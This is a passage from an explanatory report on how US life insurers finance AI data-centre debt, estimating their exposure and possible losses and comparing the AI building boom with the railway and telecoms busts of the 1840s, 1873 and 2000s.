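The evidence suggests that private ratings are too high on average, probably by one to three notches. This wouldn't cost the industry as a whole much capital. Individual insurers could have a bigger problem, because private ratings covered 36% of the portfolio at Everlake, which Blackstone owns, and 24% at Athene, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?*

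### Who makes the loan, and who keeps it?

Apollo and Athene are the best-known example of an alliance between an asset manager and an insurer. KKR owns Global Atlantic, and Brookfield bought American National in 2022 and American Equity in 2024. Blackstone relies more on managing other insurers' money. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, lists Blackstone's partnerships with AIG and Resolution Life, both from 2021. It says such alliances give insurers access to scarce long-term investments, including AI infrastructure.

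A loan to a data centre could pass through one of these alliances as follows:

1. Savers buy annuities from the insurer.
2. The asset manager finds a borrower and negotiates the loan. It may charge the borrower a fee.
3. The insurer buys the loan with the savers' money, and a rating agency gives it the rating that determines how much capital the insurer needs.
4. The insurer pays the asset manager a yearly fee based on the value of the investments it manages.
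5. The insurer's owners keep the spread. If the asset manager owns the insurer, it earns this as well as the fees.

Private equity firms began buying insurers when interest rates were low because an insurer brings in new money every time it sells an annuity, whereas an asset manager that raises money from pension funds has to persuade them again for each new fund. Johnson, Carelus and Lee (2025), in the NAIC report *Private Equity-Owned U.S. Insurer Investments Increased at Year-End 2024*, say private equity firms wanted both the steady premiums and the management fees.

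The fees can encourage managers to care more about how much they lend than about the quality of the loans. Suppose a manager charges 0.4% a year on a $10 billion portfolio, or $40 million, and the insurer has a surplus of $800 million. If the manager owns the whole insurer and the surplus is wiped out, it loses $800 million, or 20 years of fees, so it has a good reason to lend carefully. But if outside investors supplied 80% of the surplus, the manager would lose only $160 million, or four years of fees. McKinsey says the larger firms use outside investors' capital to take on more policies while earning fees for their own asset managers.

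Managers can also sell an insurer loans to companies or funds in their own group. Life and annuity insurers held more than $373 billion of investments in affiliated companies in 2024, up 17% in a year, according to AM Best's *Private Equity and Asset Managers Are Driving Growth in Affiliated Investments* (2025). Such investments can be sound, but the same group may be on both sides of the price negotiation.

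Insurers that hire an outside manager have more freedom to refuse deals. An executive at the asset manager Nuveen told the Financial Times, in *Life and annuity industry is moving into riskier assets*, that insurers increasingly want to look at each deal before they accept it. Insurers have recently asked Nuveen many questions about data-centre loans.

The NAIC counted 231 private-equity-owned insurers at the end of 2025, up from 137 a year earlier. Better identification may explain part of the increase, because NAIC staff compile the list largely by hand and include insurers in which a private equity firm owns only a small share. The 137 insurers on the earlier list had $704.3 billion of cash and investments at the end of 2024. Nearly all of it belonged to life insurers, and the total was equivalent to about 12% of the life industry's investments.

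Asset-backed and other structured securities made up 31% of these insurers' bonds, compared with 13% for all US insurers. That makes them natural buyers of data-centre securitisations, although structured securities also include many other kinds of debt.

### Why send annuities to Bermuda?

In offshore reinsurance, a US insurer passes some of its obligations, and the investments behind them, to a reinsurer in a place such as Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. The retired teacher's contract is still with the US insurer, so if the reinsurer fails, the US insurer has to pay her and may have to take back investments that have lost value.

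The reinsurer may need less capital to support the same annuities. If the $92 billion of liabilities needed $6 billion of surplus in Bermuda instead of $8 billion in the United States, the owners could use the other $2 billion to support a third more annuities. The saving can be legitimate if the foreign rules measure the risk more accurately, but it can also leave less money to absorb losses.

Obligations that US insurers had passed offshore rose by $110 billion, or 16%, in 2025, according to the NAIC's dashboard. This implies a year-end total of about $800 billion. Asset managers are on both sides of this business too. A 2023 International Monetary Fund study found that reinsurers under private equity influence had about half of the assets of Bermuda's long-term reinsurers, according to Retirement Income Journal's *How Leveraged Are Bermuda Triangle Life Insurers?* BIS researchers have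 warned that buyout firms make insurers more reliant on private investments and complex reinsurance, Insurance Journal (2024) reports.

Insurers can use reinsurance to spread risks between companies or leave a line of business, as well as to reduce capital. AM Best (2026) estimates that growth in reinsured obligations, including those reinsured within the United States, slowed to about 7% in 2025, after more than 10% in each of the four previous years.

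### Borrowing without selling an annuity

Insurers can also earn a spread on money from institutional investors. Under a funding agreement, an insurer borrows a fixed sum and promises to repay it with interest. Usually a special purpose vehicle sells notes to bond investors and lends the proceeds to the insurer on matching terms. At the end of 2025, these notes totalled roughly $300 billion, equivalent to about 5% of the life industry's investments.

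The other large source is the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of regional lenders that the US government created in the 1930s to support mortgage lending. They can borrow cheaply because investors expect the government to cover their debts if they can't. An insurer that joins can take out loans, called advances, by pledging collateral, mostly mortgages and government-backed securities. Advances to US insurers reached a record $177.9 billion in 2025, or 26% of the Home Loan Banks' lending, up from 17% in 2022.

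An insurer can't normally use a chip-backed loan as collateral for an advance, but it can pledge mortgages it already owns and lend the cash to a data centre. If it borrows $1 billion at 4.5% and lends it at 6.5%, it earns $20 million a year before costs. The borrowing also increases its debt relative to its surplus.

Unlike annuity customers, lenders in these markets can't ask for their money back early, so the insurer knows in advance when each note falls due. The NAIC considers this predictability an important protection. But an insurer that has lent the money for 20 years may need to replace a five-year note three times, and it might have to pay much higher interest if investors have become worried about its data-centre loans. Morningstar DBRS warns that heavy use of Home Loan Bank advances could also leave insurers with less flexibility in a crisis, because they can't pledge the same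 mortgages twice.

### Is most of the debt safe?

The industry's main defence is that critics confuse two kinds of private credit. The first is loans to heavily indebted companies, including the software firms whose loans have worried investors this year. The second is highly rated debt that isn't publicly traded, and insurers mostly buy this kind. Axios' *The overlooked private credit risk is in life insurance* quotes Apollo as saying that "the vast majority of private credit is private investment-grade credit".

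Regulatory figures support this. The bonds held by US insurers had an average rating of A+ at the end of 2025, and only 4.7% were junk, down from 6.1% in 2020. Private-equity-owned insurers had almost the same share of junk, with about 96% of their bonds rated investment grade at the end of 2024.

These figures depend partly on the private ratings that critics dispute. If every private rating were three notches too high, a bond rated A+ would still be investment grade, at BBB+. But any bond rated in the BBB range would be junk, and about 37% of private-equity-owned insurers' bonds were in that range. The industry's case is therefore much stronger for a campus that Meta guarantees than for one that depends on Oracle.

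An insurer can also hold several highly rated investments that depend on the same company. Voya's *Insurance Themes* (2026) warns that the insurer may not notice, because a different team may have bought each one.

The capital formula may not account for this either. It multiplies the basic charge by 2.4 for an insurer with bonds from 50 issuers, and by about 1.07 for one with bonds from 500. The NAIC's instructions let insurers identify issuers by the first six characters of a bond's identification code, which normally differ between legally separate companies. Meta, Beignet and the borrower for the El Paso campus would then count as three issuers, even though investors in all three depend on Meta.

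## How much of this debt do insurers hold, and how large a loss could they absorb?

Nobody publishes a reliable total for the data-centre debt that life insurers own. Analysts usually start with private credit instead. Their estimates of its share of US life insurers' portfolios range from about 6% to about 35%, mostly because they count different assets as private credit and divide by different totals.

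### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The lowest estimate comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which searched the investments that life insurers reported for 2025:

- Life insurers held $959 billion of securities with private placement numbers, the codes that mark debt sold directly to a few investors.
- They held $483.5 billion of securities with private letter ratings.
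- They held $389 billion of securities that met both tests and were either direct loans or structured debt with no mortgages behind it.

ICLE counts only the $389 billion as private credit, or about 6% of the assets behind insurers' guaranteed promises.

The rating agency Moody's counts $807 billion of private and hard-to-sell bonds, whether or not they have a private rating. It divides this by insurers' $4 trillion of bonds, rather than by all their assets, and gets 20%. Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, counts everything with a private placement number and gets 23.4% of bonds for all US insurers. ICLE's $959 billion gives almost the same share for life insurers alone.

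The widest measure also includes bonds sold under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell bonds to large institutions without registering them with the US securities regulator. These institutions can trade the bonds with each other, so many are about as easy to sell as public bonds. On this measure, 48.4% of life insurers' bonds are privately placed, up from 37.4% five years earlier (Woleben and Zawacki, 2026, *2026 US Insurance Investments Market Report*).

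The next table compares all four amounts with life insurers' total bonds and total investments. These were $4.0 trillion and $6.1 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion* (Wong and Vento, 2026).

| What counts as private credit | Amount | Share of bonds | Share of all investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLE's definition | $389 billion | 10% | 6% |
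| Moody's private and hard-to-sell bonds | $807 billion | 20% | 13% |
| Securities with private placement numbers | $959 billion | 24% | 16% |
| All privately placed bonds | $1,930 billion | 48% | 32% |

The last row probably explains why the research firm CreditSights puts the share at nearly a third. The International Monetary Fund has used a figure of about 35%, which it attributes to Moody's, although Moody's gets 20% when it counts only hard-to-sell bonds. The 35% figure may include some of life insurers' $833 billion of mortgages. Market commentary has since repeated it, and AllMind AI, for example, describes it as exposure to "private lending".

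A 10% loss on these holdings would equal 7% of life insurers' surplus under ICLE's definition and 36% under the widest one. But a 10% loss is much less likely under the widest definition, because it includes many ordinary bonds from large companies.

Athene's share of private credit also depends on the definition. Its *Asset Portfolio Compendium* (2026) puts the share at 0.4%, 20% or 63% of the company's $387 billion of investments. The lowest figure covers only junk-rated loans to heavily indebted companies, and the highest includes mortgages and Rule 144A bonds. The middle figure, $75 billion, uses a definition close to Moody's. Athene calculates that its large competitors average 26% on that basis. About 94% of the $75 billion is investment grade, although nearly half is in the BBB range, just above junk.

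Exposure also varies widely between insurers. More than half of the 342 insurance groups in ICLE's data hold no private credit, while one has nearly 28% of its assets in it. Ten insurers own 44% of the industry's hard-to-sell bonds but only 24% of all its bonds, according to Moody's figures reported in *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks* (Recamara, 2026). Hard-to-sell bonds therefore make up about 37% of those ten insurers' bonds, compared with 15% for everyone else. These bonds are also somewhat riskier, with 9% rated junk compared with 5% of all bonds.

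### What the regulators can't measure

State regulators see far more detail than the public does, but they don't have a good total either. In its August 2026 dashboard, the NAIC says private credit is a challenge to define and measure, but that "no matter how you define it, it appears to be a significant risk". As a stand-in, it counts bonds with private letter ratings, which make up about 8% of all bonds held by US insurers.

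The dashboard also has a new measure of hard-to-value assets. Accountants put an asset in "Level 3" if its value depends on estimates that nobody can check against market prices. These assets make up 17% of US insurers' cash and investments, or about $1.6 trillion. The NAIC notes that they include many private credit investments.

The dashboard has no separate figure for life insurers. If their share were also 17%, they would have about $1 trillion of these assets, almost twice their surplus. Overvaluing them by 5% would then be an error of $52 billion, or about 10% of surplus. The error might not show for years, because life insurers generally keep bonds in their accounts at cost unless the borrower is in serious trouble. That keeps them from having to react to every fall in prices, but it also makes reported surplus a poor early warning of losses.

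Other exposures are missing from the usual counts:

- **Offshore vehicles.** A sidecar is a reinsurer that outside investors fund to take on part of an insurer's business. Bermuda's life and annuity sidecar market has quadrupled since 2021, and most of the vehicles don't reveal what assets they hold, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit backs your clients' annuities, but disclosure is thin*.
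- **Default protection.** Barclays wants to buy protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, as Duarte and Shaw (2026), in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt*, report. An insurer that sells this protection takes on the risk of default without owning any of the debt. The sellers may not be life insurers, but a count of bondholders would miss them in any case.

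The figures should improve, because in March 2026 the NAIC adopted reporting rules that will make insurers classify their private investments more precisely. Ross expects the rules to make private credit easier to analyse.

### How much of it is in data centres?

Insurers' private credit holdings are a poor measure of their data-centre debt, because private credit also includes loans to software companies, aircraft leases and much else, while some data-centre debt is ordinary bonds issued by hyperscalers. Insurers report their investments by legal type, so a bond backed by data-centre rent can fall in the same category as one backed by credit-card debt. Moody's Ratings (2025) listed data-centre securitisations among the growing parts of private credit and warned that some insurers have a large exposure to a single borrower.

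The most specific estimate is a tally attributed to Barclays in October 2026. It has circulated as a repost, without the definitions needed to check it, so it deserves less weight than the insurers' own accounts. According to the tally:

- Life insurers own about 15% of public data-centre credit.
- They own up to 85% of some deals.
- Athene's digital-infrastructure holdings equal 105% of its statutory surplus.

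The figure of 105% of regulatory capital for Athene looks high, though not impossible. Athene's American and Bermudian insurers had $35 billion of regulatory capital at the end of 2025, and its *Investor Relations* page now gives $38 billion. Its holdings would therefore be $37–40 billion, or roughly 10% of its investments. That would be about as much as Apollo as a whole put into new infrastructure, digital platforms and computing from 2022 to 2025, which was about $38 billion according to Milliman.

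The tally of Athene's "digital infrastructure" debt could be accurate, because Athene can also buy debt that other firms arrange, and lending has grown quickly in 2026. But the category may include phone towers and fibre networks as well as data centres. The tally may also compare the whole group's holdings with the surplus of its American companies alone, which would make the ratio look worse than it is.

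A ratio above 100% is also less alarming than it sounds, because life insurers' investments are many times their surplus, so any large category of investment can exceed it. Their mortgages, for example, equal 154% of surplus.

We can roughly estimate the loss for the whole industry. The bonds, project loans, private credit and securitisations described in the first section total about $1 trillion. If life insurers held 15% of it, or $150 billion, a 30% loss would cost them $45 billion, or 8% of surplus. They probably hold a larger share of the private debt than of the public debt. If their overall share were 30%, the same loss rate would cost them $90 billion, or 17% of surplus.

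Both losses would be painful but survivable for the industry as a whole. The smaller one is about equal to life insurers' net income in 2025, which the NAIC put at $46.4 billion. An insurer that has bought much more than its share of this debt would be in greater danger.

### What would a 30% loss do to one insurer?

A loss of 1% on all life insurers' investments would be $61 billion, or about 11% of their $540.7 billion surplus. Athene calculates that write-downs at a group of large life insurers averaged 0.12% of investments a year from 2021 to 2025, so a 1% loss would equal about eight years of write-downs at that rate.

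The insurer from earlier sections has $100 billion of assets and a surplus of $8 billion. At the Barclays ratio, its holdings would equal 105% of its surplus, or $8.4 billion. In this example, it starts with 4.4 times the capital that the formula requires, like the industry as a whole (Athene's ratio is 4.41). The table leaves out tax and any change in required capital.

| Loss on the holdings | Money lost | Share of surplus lost | Capital compared with the requirement |
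|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | 5% | 4.2 times |
| 15% | $1.3 billion | 16% | 3.7 times |
| 30% | $2.5 billion | 32% | 3.0 times |

Even after a 30% loss, the insurer has three times the required capital. Losses on data-centre debt alone would wipe out its surplus only if the debt lost 95% of its value. The insurer also earns an annual profit, $1 billion in the earlier example, which would cover the 5% loss and most of the 15% loss.

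In the earlier examples, lenders who lost both their tenant and much of their collateral's value recovered about 60% of what they were owed. At that rate, a 30% loss would require borrowers owing three-quarters of the money to default. This would be almost unthinkable for a portfolio of unrelated companies, but it is easier to imagine if most of the data centres depend on the same two or three tenants.

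The calculation understates the insurer's losses if other investments fall at the same time. A slump that emptied data centres would probably also hurt the insurer's technology shares, its loans to AI suppliers and perhaps its office mortgages. If these other investments lost 2% of their value, the insurer would lose another $1.8 billion. Together with the 30% loss on data centres, that would use up more than half of its surplus.

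The capital ratio may also miss some risks. The NAIC warns that required capital is a regulatory minimum and may not reflect all the risks insurers take, including those from the large shift of obligations to offshore reinsurers.

### What if nobody defaults?

A downgrade can weaken an insurer before any borrower misses a payment, because it raises the capital requirement.

Suppose the insurer's $8.4 billion of data-centre debt is rated BBB and the agencies cut all of it to BB. The basic requirement for that debt rises from $128 million to $381 million. The insurer still has its $8 billion surplus, but the minimum for the whole company goes from about $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion, so its capital falls from 4.4 to 3.9 times the requirement. It would have to lose about $1 billion in cash for the ratio to fall as far. (This leaves out the formula's adjustments for diversification.)

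A downgrade from A to BBB would add only $59 million to the requirement and leave the ratio at 4.3. The danger lies mainly in downgrades from investment grade to junk.

In a slump, losses and downgrades would probably happen together. If the insurer lost 15% of the holdings and rating agencies cut the rest to BB, its ratio would drop to about 3.3. That is still well above the minimum, but its managers might want to rebuild the ratio by keeping more profit, raising money from shareholders, selling fewer annuities or getting rid of the downgraded bonds. Each option is harder if other insurers need to do the same.

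### Are insurers with more private debt weaker?

ICLE found that the insurers with the most private credit looked further from failure than other insurers, the opposite of what we might expect if private credit were already damaging them.

ICLE's researchers first built a model to estimate how likely each insurer was to fail. They used yearly accounts from 1997 to 2025 and counted an insurer as failing if regulators began formal proceedings, such as taking control of it or liquidating it, within two years of those accounts. The model is I = α + βX + ε, where I is an insurer's underlying tendency to fail, X is a list of its characteristics, β is the weight on each one, α is a constant and ε is the part the model can't explain. They started with 12 financial ratios that regulators use as warning signs, plus measures of size, debt and ownership, and kept the ones that helped predict failure.

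The model's average estimated chance of failure was 6.2% for insurers that regulators soon moved against and 0.2% for the others, so it separates the two groups fairly well. But it is based on only 46 failures among nearly 11,800 yearly observations.

The researchers then compared these estimates with each insurer's share of assets in private debt. An insurer with 10 percentage points more private debt had an estimated chance of failure about 0.13 points lower. This link was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but private debt explained only 0.3% of the variation between insurers. The link was slightly smaller for changes within the same insurer over time, and could easily have been chance (p = 0.34).

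This is evidence against the idea that the weakest insurers have invested heavily in private debt. ICLE receives money from companies on several sides of the debate. It does not claim that private debt makes insurers safer, and suggests that stronger insurers may just be better at finding and managing these investments.

Insurers with more private debt may be less likely to fail because they are bigger. In ICLE's model, an insurer is less likely to fail if its group has a larger surplus, and large groups own most of the private debt. The extra buying of privately rated bonds by thinly capitalised insurers after the 2021 reform also suggests that holding private debt is not a sign of a safer insurer.

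A bigger weakness is that the comparison uses estimated chances of failure, not actual failures. The model calculates these estimates from insurers' own accounts. An insurer that owns overvalued loans paying high interest will report good profits and a healthy surplus, so its estimated chance of failure will probably be low until the loans go bad.

The comparison also covers only six years, because the NAIC's data identify private letter ratings only from 2020, and those years included no long wave of defaults. A similar test of mortgage investors using data up to 2006 would probably have found them financially sound too.

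The test provides little evidence about data centres in particular. ICLE reports similar results with other definitions of private debt, but its main definition requires both a private placement number and a private letter rating. That probably excludes Hyperion's bonds, which S&P rated and which now trade among large investors. Most of the data centres that insurers have financed in this boom had not opened by the end of 2025, when ICLE's data stop.

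## What happened when railways and telecoms networks were overbuilt?

Data-centre lenders have never been through a wave of defaults, but investors in railways and telecoms networks have. British companies built too many railways in the 1840s, American railroads borrowed too much before 1873, and American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. Investors lost heavily each time. The panic of 1873 brought down about 100 banks, but the telecoms collapse did not cause a banking crisis.

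### How does the AI boom compare in size?

Van Nieuwerburgh compares American building booms by their average yearly investment as a share of GDP. The last column gives a rough total for each boom, calculated by multiplying its average by the number of years it lasted.

| Boom | Years | Yearly investment, share of GDP | Total, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 62% |
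| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 22% |

AI has the highest yearly figure, but its total would be only about a third of the railroads'. The 2.8% is also mostly a projection, based on developers building all 200 gigawatts of their announced plans, which is unlikely. If they built half, the figure would be 1.4%, lower than for the highways. Still, the 2026 spending guidance from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta already comes to a little over 2% of American GDP, although some of that money will go abroad.

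The measure leaves out most of what a lender needs to know, including who paid, how much they borrowed and how long the assets lasted. Fuel taxes paid for most of the interstate highways, so lenders couldn't have gone bankrupt if the roads had gone unused. Averages also hide peak years such as 1847, when railway investment in Britain reached 6.7% of GDP, according to estimates cited in *Bubbles and Leverage* (Campbell, 2010).

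### Britain's railway mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Interest rates were low and the existing lines paid good dividends, so promoters rushed to propose new ones. Parliament approved another 8,000 miles between 1844 and 1846. Companies never built many of those miles, but the network still roughly tripled by 1851.

Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). They could take a large risk without borrowing from a bank because they could buy shares in instalments. An investor paid a deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company "called" for it during construction.

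Suppose an investor pays £2 for a £20 share and owes the other £18. If people come to expect the fully paid share to be worth £22, the investor can sell the part-paid share for about £4, so a 10% rise doubles the investor's money. If people expect it to be worth only £18, the part-paid share is worth nothing, and the company can still sue the investor for the £18.

By the end of 1845, investors had paid only £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised to the new railway companies. The stock market listed 186 of these companies, but Campbell calculates that together they had collected enough money to finish about 18 railways.

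Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845. The Bank of England raised interest rates that October, and by late 1849 share prices had fallen by 64%. But construction spending kept rising until 1847 because companies could still call for the unpaid instalments on their shares. Many investors sold some shares to pay the calls on others. Across 971 calls, Campbell found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7% relative to other railway shares in the week of a call. About half of that loss remained after five weeks.

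The calls made the fall worse, but the main problem was that the railways earned too little. Promoters had told investors that a mile of track would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, according to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*. If running costs took 40% of revenue, as investors expected, the profit would be £1,200, a 6% return. Odlyzko's estimates of what went wrong reduce that return as follows:

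- Construction cost about 50% more than planned, which cuts the return to 4%.
- Revenue was 30–40% lower than planned. At 35% lower, the return falls to 2.6%.
- Running costs took about 50% of revenue instead of 40%, which leaves 2.2%.

Dividends on ordinary railway shares averaged about 2.8% from 1849 to 1858, while investors had hoped for 10%, according to Odlyzko's *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012). British government bonds paid about 3% with almost no risk.

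Historians disagree about whether investors were foolish. Odlyzko thinks they ignored clear evidence that there wouldn't be enough traffic. Campbell finds that the new shares weren't overpriced compared with other companies' shares, because the railways needed to pay only about 5.3% on the money invested to justify the share prices, and they promised an average of 7.9% in their prospectuses. The two views are compatible, because the prices were reasonable given the railways' forecasts, but those forecasts were badly wrong.

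The established railways had a better reason to expand. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that they built new routes and bought other companies to defend their positions, and that this may have been better for them than not expanding. The hyperscalers could be in the same situation today, with each sensibly trying to keep up with its rivals while the industry as a whole builds too much.

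Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. Charlotte Brontë's railway shares, which had once traded at £120, were worth £20 by 1849. People who held railway bonds or preference shares, which receive dividends before ordinary shares, almost always did very well, because ordinary shareholders had put in enough money to absorb the losses.

Some banks did fail in 1847, but railways were only part of the reason. According to a New York Fed history of the crisis, the immediate cause was the failed harvests of 1846, with the fall in railway shares as background. Britain paid for imported food in gold. The Bank of England had to back new banknotes with gold or government debt, so it restricted its lending as gold left the country. Grain merchants who had bet on high food prices went bankrupt when prices fell. In October, the Royal Bank of Liverpool and three other banks closed in a single week.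 The panic eased after the government let the Bank issue notes without gold behind them.

Railway construction was near its peak at the time and competed with other businesses for scarce money. It probably left Britain less able to cope with a bad harvest, even though the railways' own bondholders were mostly safe.

### Jay Cooke and the panic of 1873

American companies laid more than 30,000 miles of track in the five years before 1873. The first transcontinental line opened in 1869 and encouraged others, and money flowed in from American and foreign investors (Financial History, 2023). American railroads raised about half of their capital from bonds and relied much more on debt than British railways did.

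The Philadelphia banker Jay Cooke became famous for selling government bonds to the public during the Civil War. In 1870 his firm agreed to sell $100 million of bonds for the Northern Pacific, a railway from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. The bonds paid 7.3% interest and were secured partly by land the government had granted to the railway. Much of this collateral was nearly empty land that would be worth little unless the railway opened and brought settlers.

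The crisis developed in several steps:

1. The Vienna stock market crashed in May 1873, and European investors became less willing to buy American railroad bonds.
2. Cooke couldn't sell enough Northern Pacific bonds, so his firm kept construction going with its own money and its depositors'.
3. The firm ran out of cash and closed on 18 September.
4. Depositors elsewhere withdrew their savings, and country banks withdrew the reserves they kept in New York.
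5. New York banks demanded repayment from stockbrokers who had borrowed against shares and bonds. The brokers had to sell, which pushed prices down further.

The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and the city's banks limited cash withdrawals. About a quarter of American railroads went bankrupt. The downturn lasted until 1879, longer than any other in the official American record.

Bondholders in the United States and Europe lost money, and so did people who had never bought a railroad bond. The Freedman's Savings Bank held the savings of tens of thousands of formerly enslaved people. Cooke's brother Henry had chaired its finance committee, and the bank had lent money to Cooke's firm. Bad property loans also contributed heavily to the bank's failure in 1874.

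The panic of 1873 is the most worrying precedent for today's boom because long-term construction depended on money that depositors could withdraw on demand. Cooke's firm would have lost money on the Northern Pacific anyway, but without depositors it might have failed more slowly, and the panic might not have spread so fast.

### American telecoms, 1996–2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition. New companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3 raced established ones to build national and international fibre networks. Total telecoms investment came to about $630 billion over eight years, or 0.8% of GDP over that period. Long-haul fibre in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, according to Odlyzko.

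The builders relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which implied about 2,000-fold growth over three years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, or growing 8-fold over three years. Demand was booming, but the companies had built for far more. New equipment also let each strand of fibre carry many times more data, so the same traffic needed fewer strands.

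Telecoms companies borrowed much of the money. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that they had borrowed more than $1 trillion worldwide between 1998 and 2001. Equipment makers also lent to their customers. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised about $8 billion of this vendor finance by 2000, and its competitors Nortel and Cisco made similar loans.

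In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that provided wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar spent much of the money on Lucent's equipment, and Lucent could report the sales before Winstar had earned enough to pay for them. In April 2001, Lucent refused to lend more and Winstar went bankrupt, so Lucent lost a borrower and a customer on the same day. Lucent lost about $28 billion over its 2001 and 2002 financial years, mostly because orders collapsed across the industry, though bad loans to customers added to the losses. Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave carries a similar risk, but the investment is much smaller relative to Nvidia's sales.

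Technology shares began to fall in March 2000. Many telecoms companies were making losses and needed new funding to pay interest on their existing debt, and they now struggled to raise it. Prices for network capacity were also falling steeply. Estimates at the time put the share of installed fibre in use below 5%. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to lay spare strands at the same time. But several companies had duplicated that expense by digging trenches along the same routes.

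Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, which made it the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. It had hidden its falling profits with an enormous accounting fraud. Odlyzko argues that fraud in the railway mania concealed the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them, and the same is probably true of WorldCom.

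Most of WorldCom's bondholders received new bonds and shares worth about 36 cents for each dollar they were owed. Companies defaulted on about $97 billion of American junk bonds in 2002, more of it in telecoms than in any other industry. The defaulted bonds sold for about 25 cents on the dollar.

### Why was there no banking crisis in 2002?

At 25 cents on the dollar, the loss on those junk bonds was about $73 billion, or 0.7% of a year's GDP. This was large, but it fell mainly on investors who could bear it. Mutual funds and pension funds held many of the bonds and had borrowed little to buy them. Shareholders lost far more than bondholders, but they can become poorer without defaulting.

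Banks had also lent to telecoms companies, but they had usually shared the loans among many lenders. Greenspan said that credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, had moved some of the losses from banks to insurers, pension funds and others with long-term liabilities. Only 15 federally insured American banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined.

The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which supported house prices and consumer spending. The recession lasted only eight months, and output barely fell.

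The collapse still damaged the economy. *Financing the AI boom* compares economic growth during several investment booms with growth in the year after each one. Growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average, and it slowed most after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP. An AI slump could therefore hurt the economy even if no banks failed.

### Do booms built on debt do more harm?

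Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, examined share and house prices in 17 countries over a 140-year period. They identified a bubble when prices rose well above trend and then fell sharply. They compared how GDP per person changed in recessions that followed different kinds of bubble.

In a normal recession, the economy shrinks for a year and regains its previous peak in the second, according to *What are the economic costs of asset price bubbles?* (2015), a World Economic Forum summary of results from 140 recessions. Recessions after a share-price bubble were worse than normal if credit had grown quickly beforehand, but not if it had grown slowly, according to Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*.

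Jordà and colleagues found that the most harmful combination was a housing bubble with rapid credit growth. It did more than twice as much damage as a share-price bubble with rapid credit growth, and GDP per person could still be below its starting level five years later.

This supports the concern about AI companies' switch from cash to borrowing, but we can't simply put AI in one of the study's categories, because the study measures bank lending across a whole economy. The AI debt described in the first section is about $1 trillion, or roughly 3% of American GDP, and much of it is bonds and private credit that wouldn't count as bank loans. The AI boom could therefore look like a share-price bubble with little credit on the study's measure, even if the debt were dangerously concentrated in a few insurers.

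The telecoms boom also shows that debt in a single industry can be disastrous for that industry's lenders without causing a deep recession. Housing debt is different because it is so widespread. When house prices fall, millions of families cut their spending at the same time.

### Which boom does AI resemble?

AI data centres look worse than fibre networks in one way, because their most expensive part, the chips, wears out quickly. Fibre laid in 1999 can still carry traffic, but chips that lose 30% of their value each year are worth about a quarter of their cost after four years.

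A glut of computing may not last as long as the glut of fibre did, because chips have short lives. Unused fibre stayed in the ground and held down prices for years. If companies stopped buying new chips, the supply of computing would shrink as the old ones became obsolete, and the surviving data centres could raise their rents. This would help only lenders whose borrowers survived until rents rose.

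AI's customers are much stronger financially than the telecoms companies' customers were. Today's data centres are busy, and most of the hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses. According to Channels TV, Luis de Guindos, then vice-president of the European Central Bank, said the situation was not directly comparable with the dot-com bubble because companies were healthier. The bank has since become more worried. In November 2026 it drew parallels between the two booms and warned of an abrupt sell-off as technology companies take on debt, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

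CoreWeave, which is losing money and constantly needs new loans, looks much more like the telecoms companies of 2000 than Meta does. But a good credit rating doesn't fully protect lenders. WorldCom's bonds were rated investment grade until May 2002, about ten weeks before it went bankrupt. Meta has far more profit to cover its commitments than WorldCom had, and there is no sign that Meta's accounts are false.

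The share of investment funded by debt varies so much between data centres that an average isn't very useful. Morgan Stanley expected debt to fund about 40% of the total, a smaller share than bonds supplied to American railroads in 1873. But debt funds about 90% of Meta's Hyperion data centre. That leaves very little of the shareholder equity that protected British railway bondholders, so lenders depend on Meta's guarantee instead.

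Anthropic's computing contracts and the hyperscalers' leases also resemble the British railway calls. If investors lose confidence, these commitments will keep some construction going, as the calls did after 1845. The payments would protect builders and lenders at first, but would also fund more capacity during a slump and drain cash from the companies making them.

A 30% loss on today's $1 trillion of AI debt would be $300 billion, or about 0.9% of GDP. Relative to the economy, that is only slightly larger than the junk-bond losses of 2002, and the American economy could probably absorb it if it were spread as widely as those losses were. But Greenspan's reassurance about insurers is less comforting now, because AIG's near-collapse in 2008 showed that an insurer can itself endanger the financial system. A few life insurers also hold much of the industry's private debt.

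The AI boom therefore most resembles the telecoms boom, though its companies are stronger and its assets less durable. It would more closely resemble the railway crisis of 1873 if its lenders depended on money that their own customers or creditors could withdraw quickly.

### Who owned the networks when they became useful?

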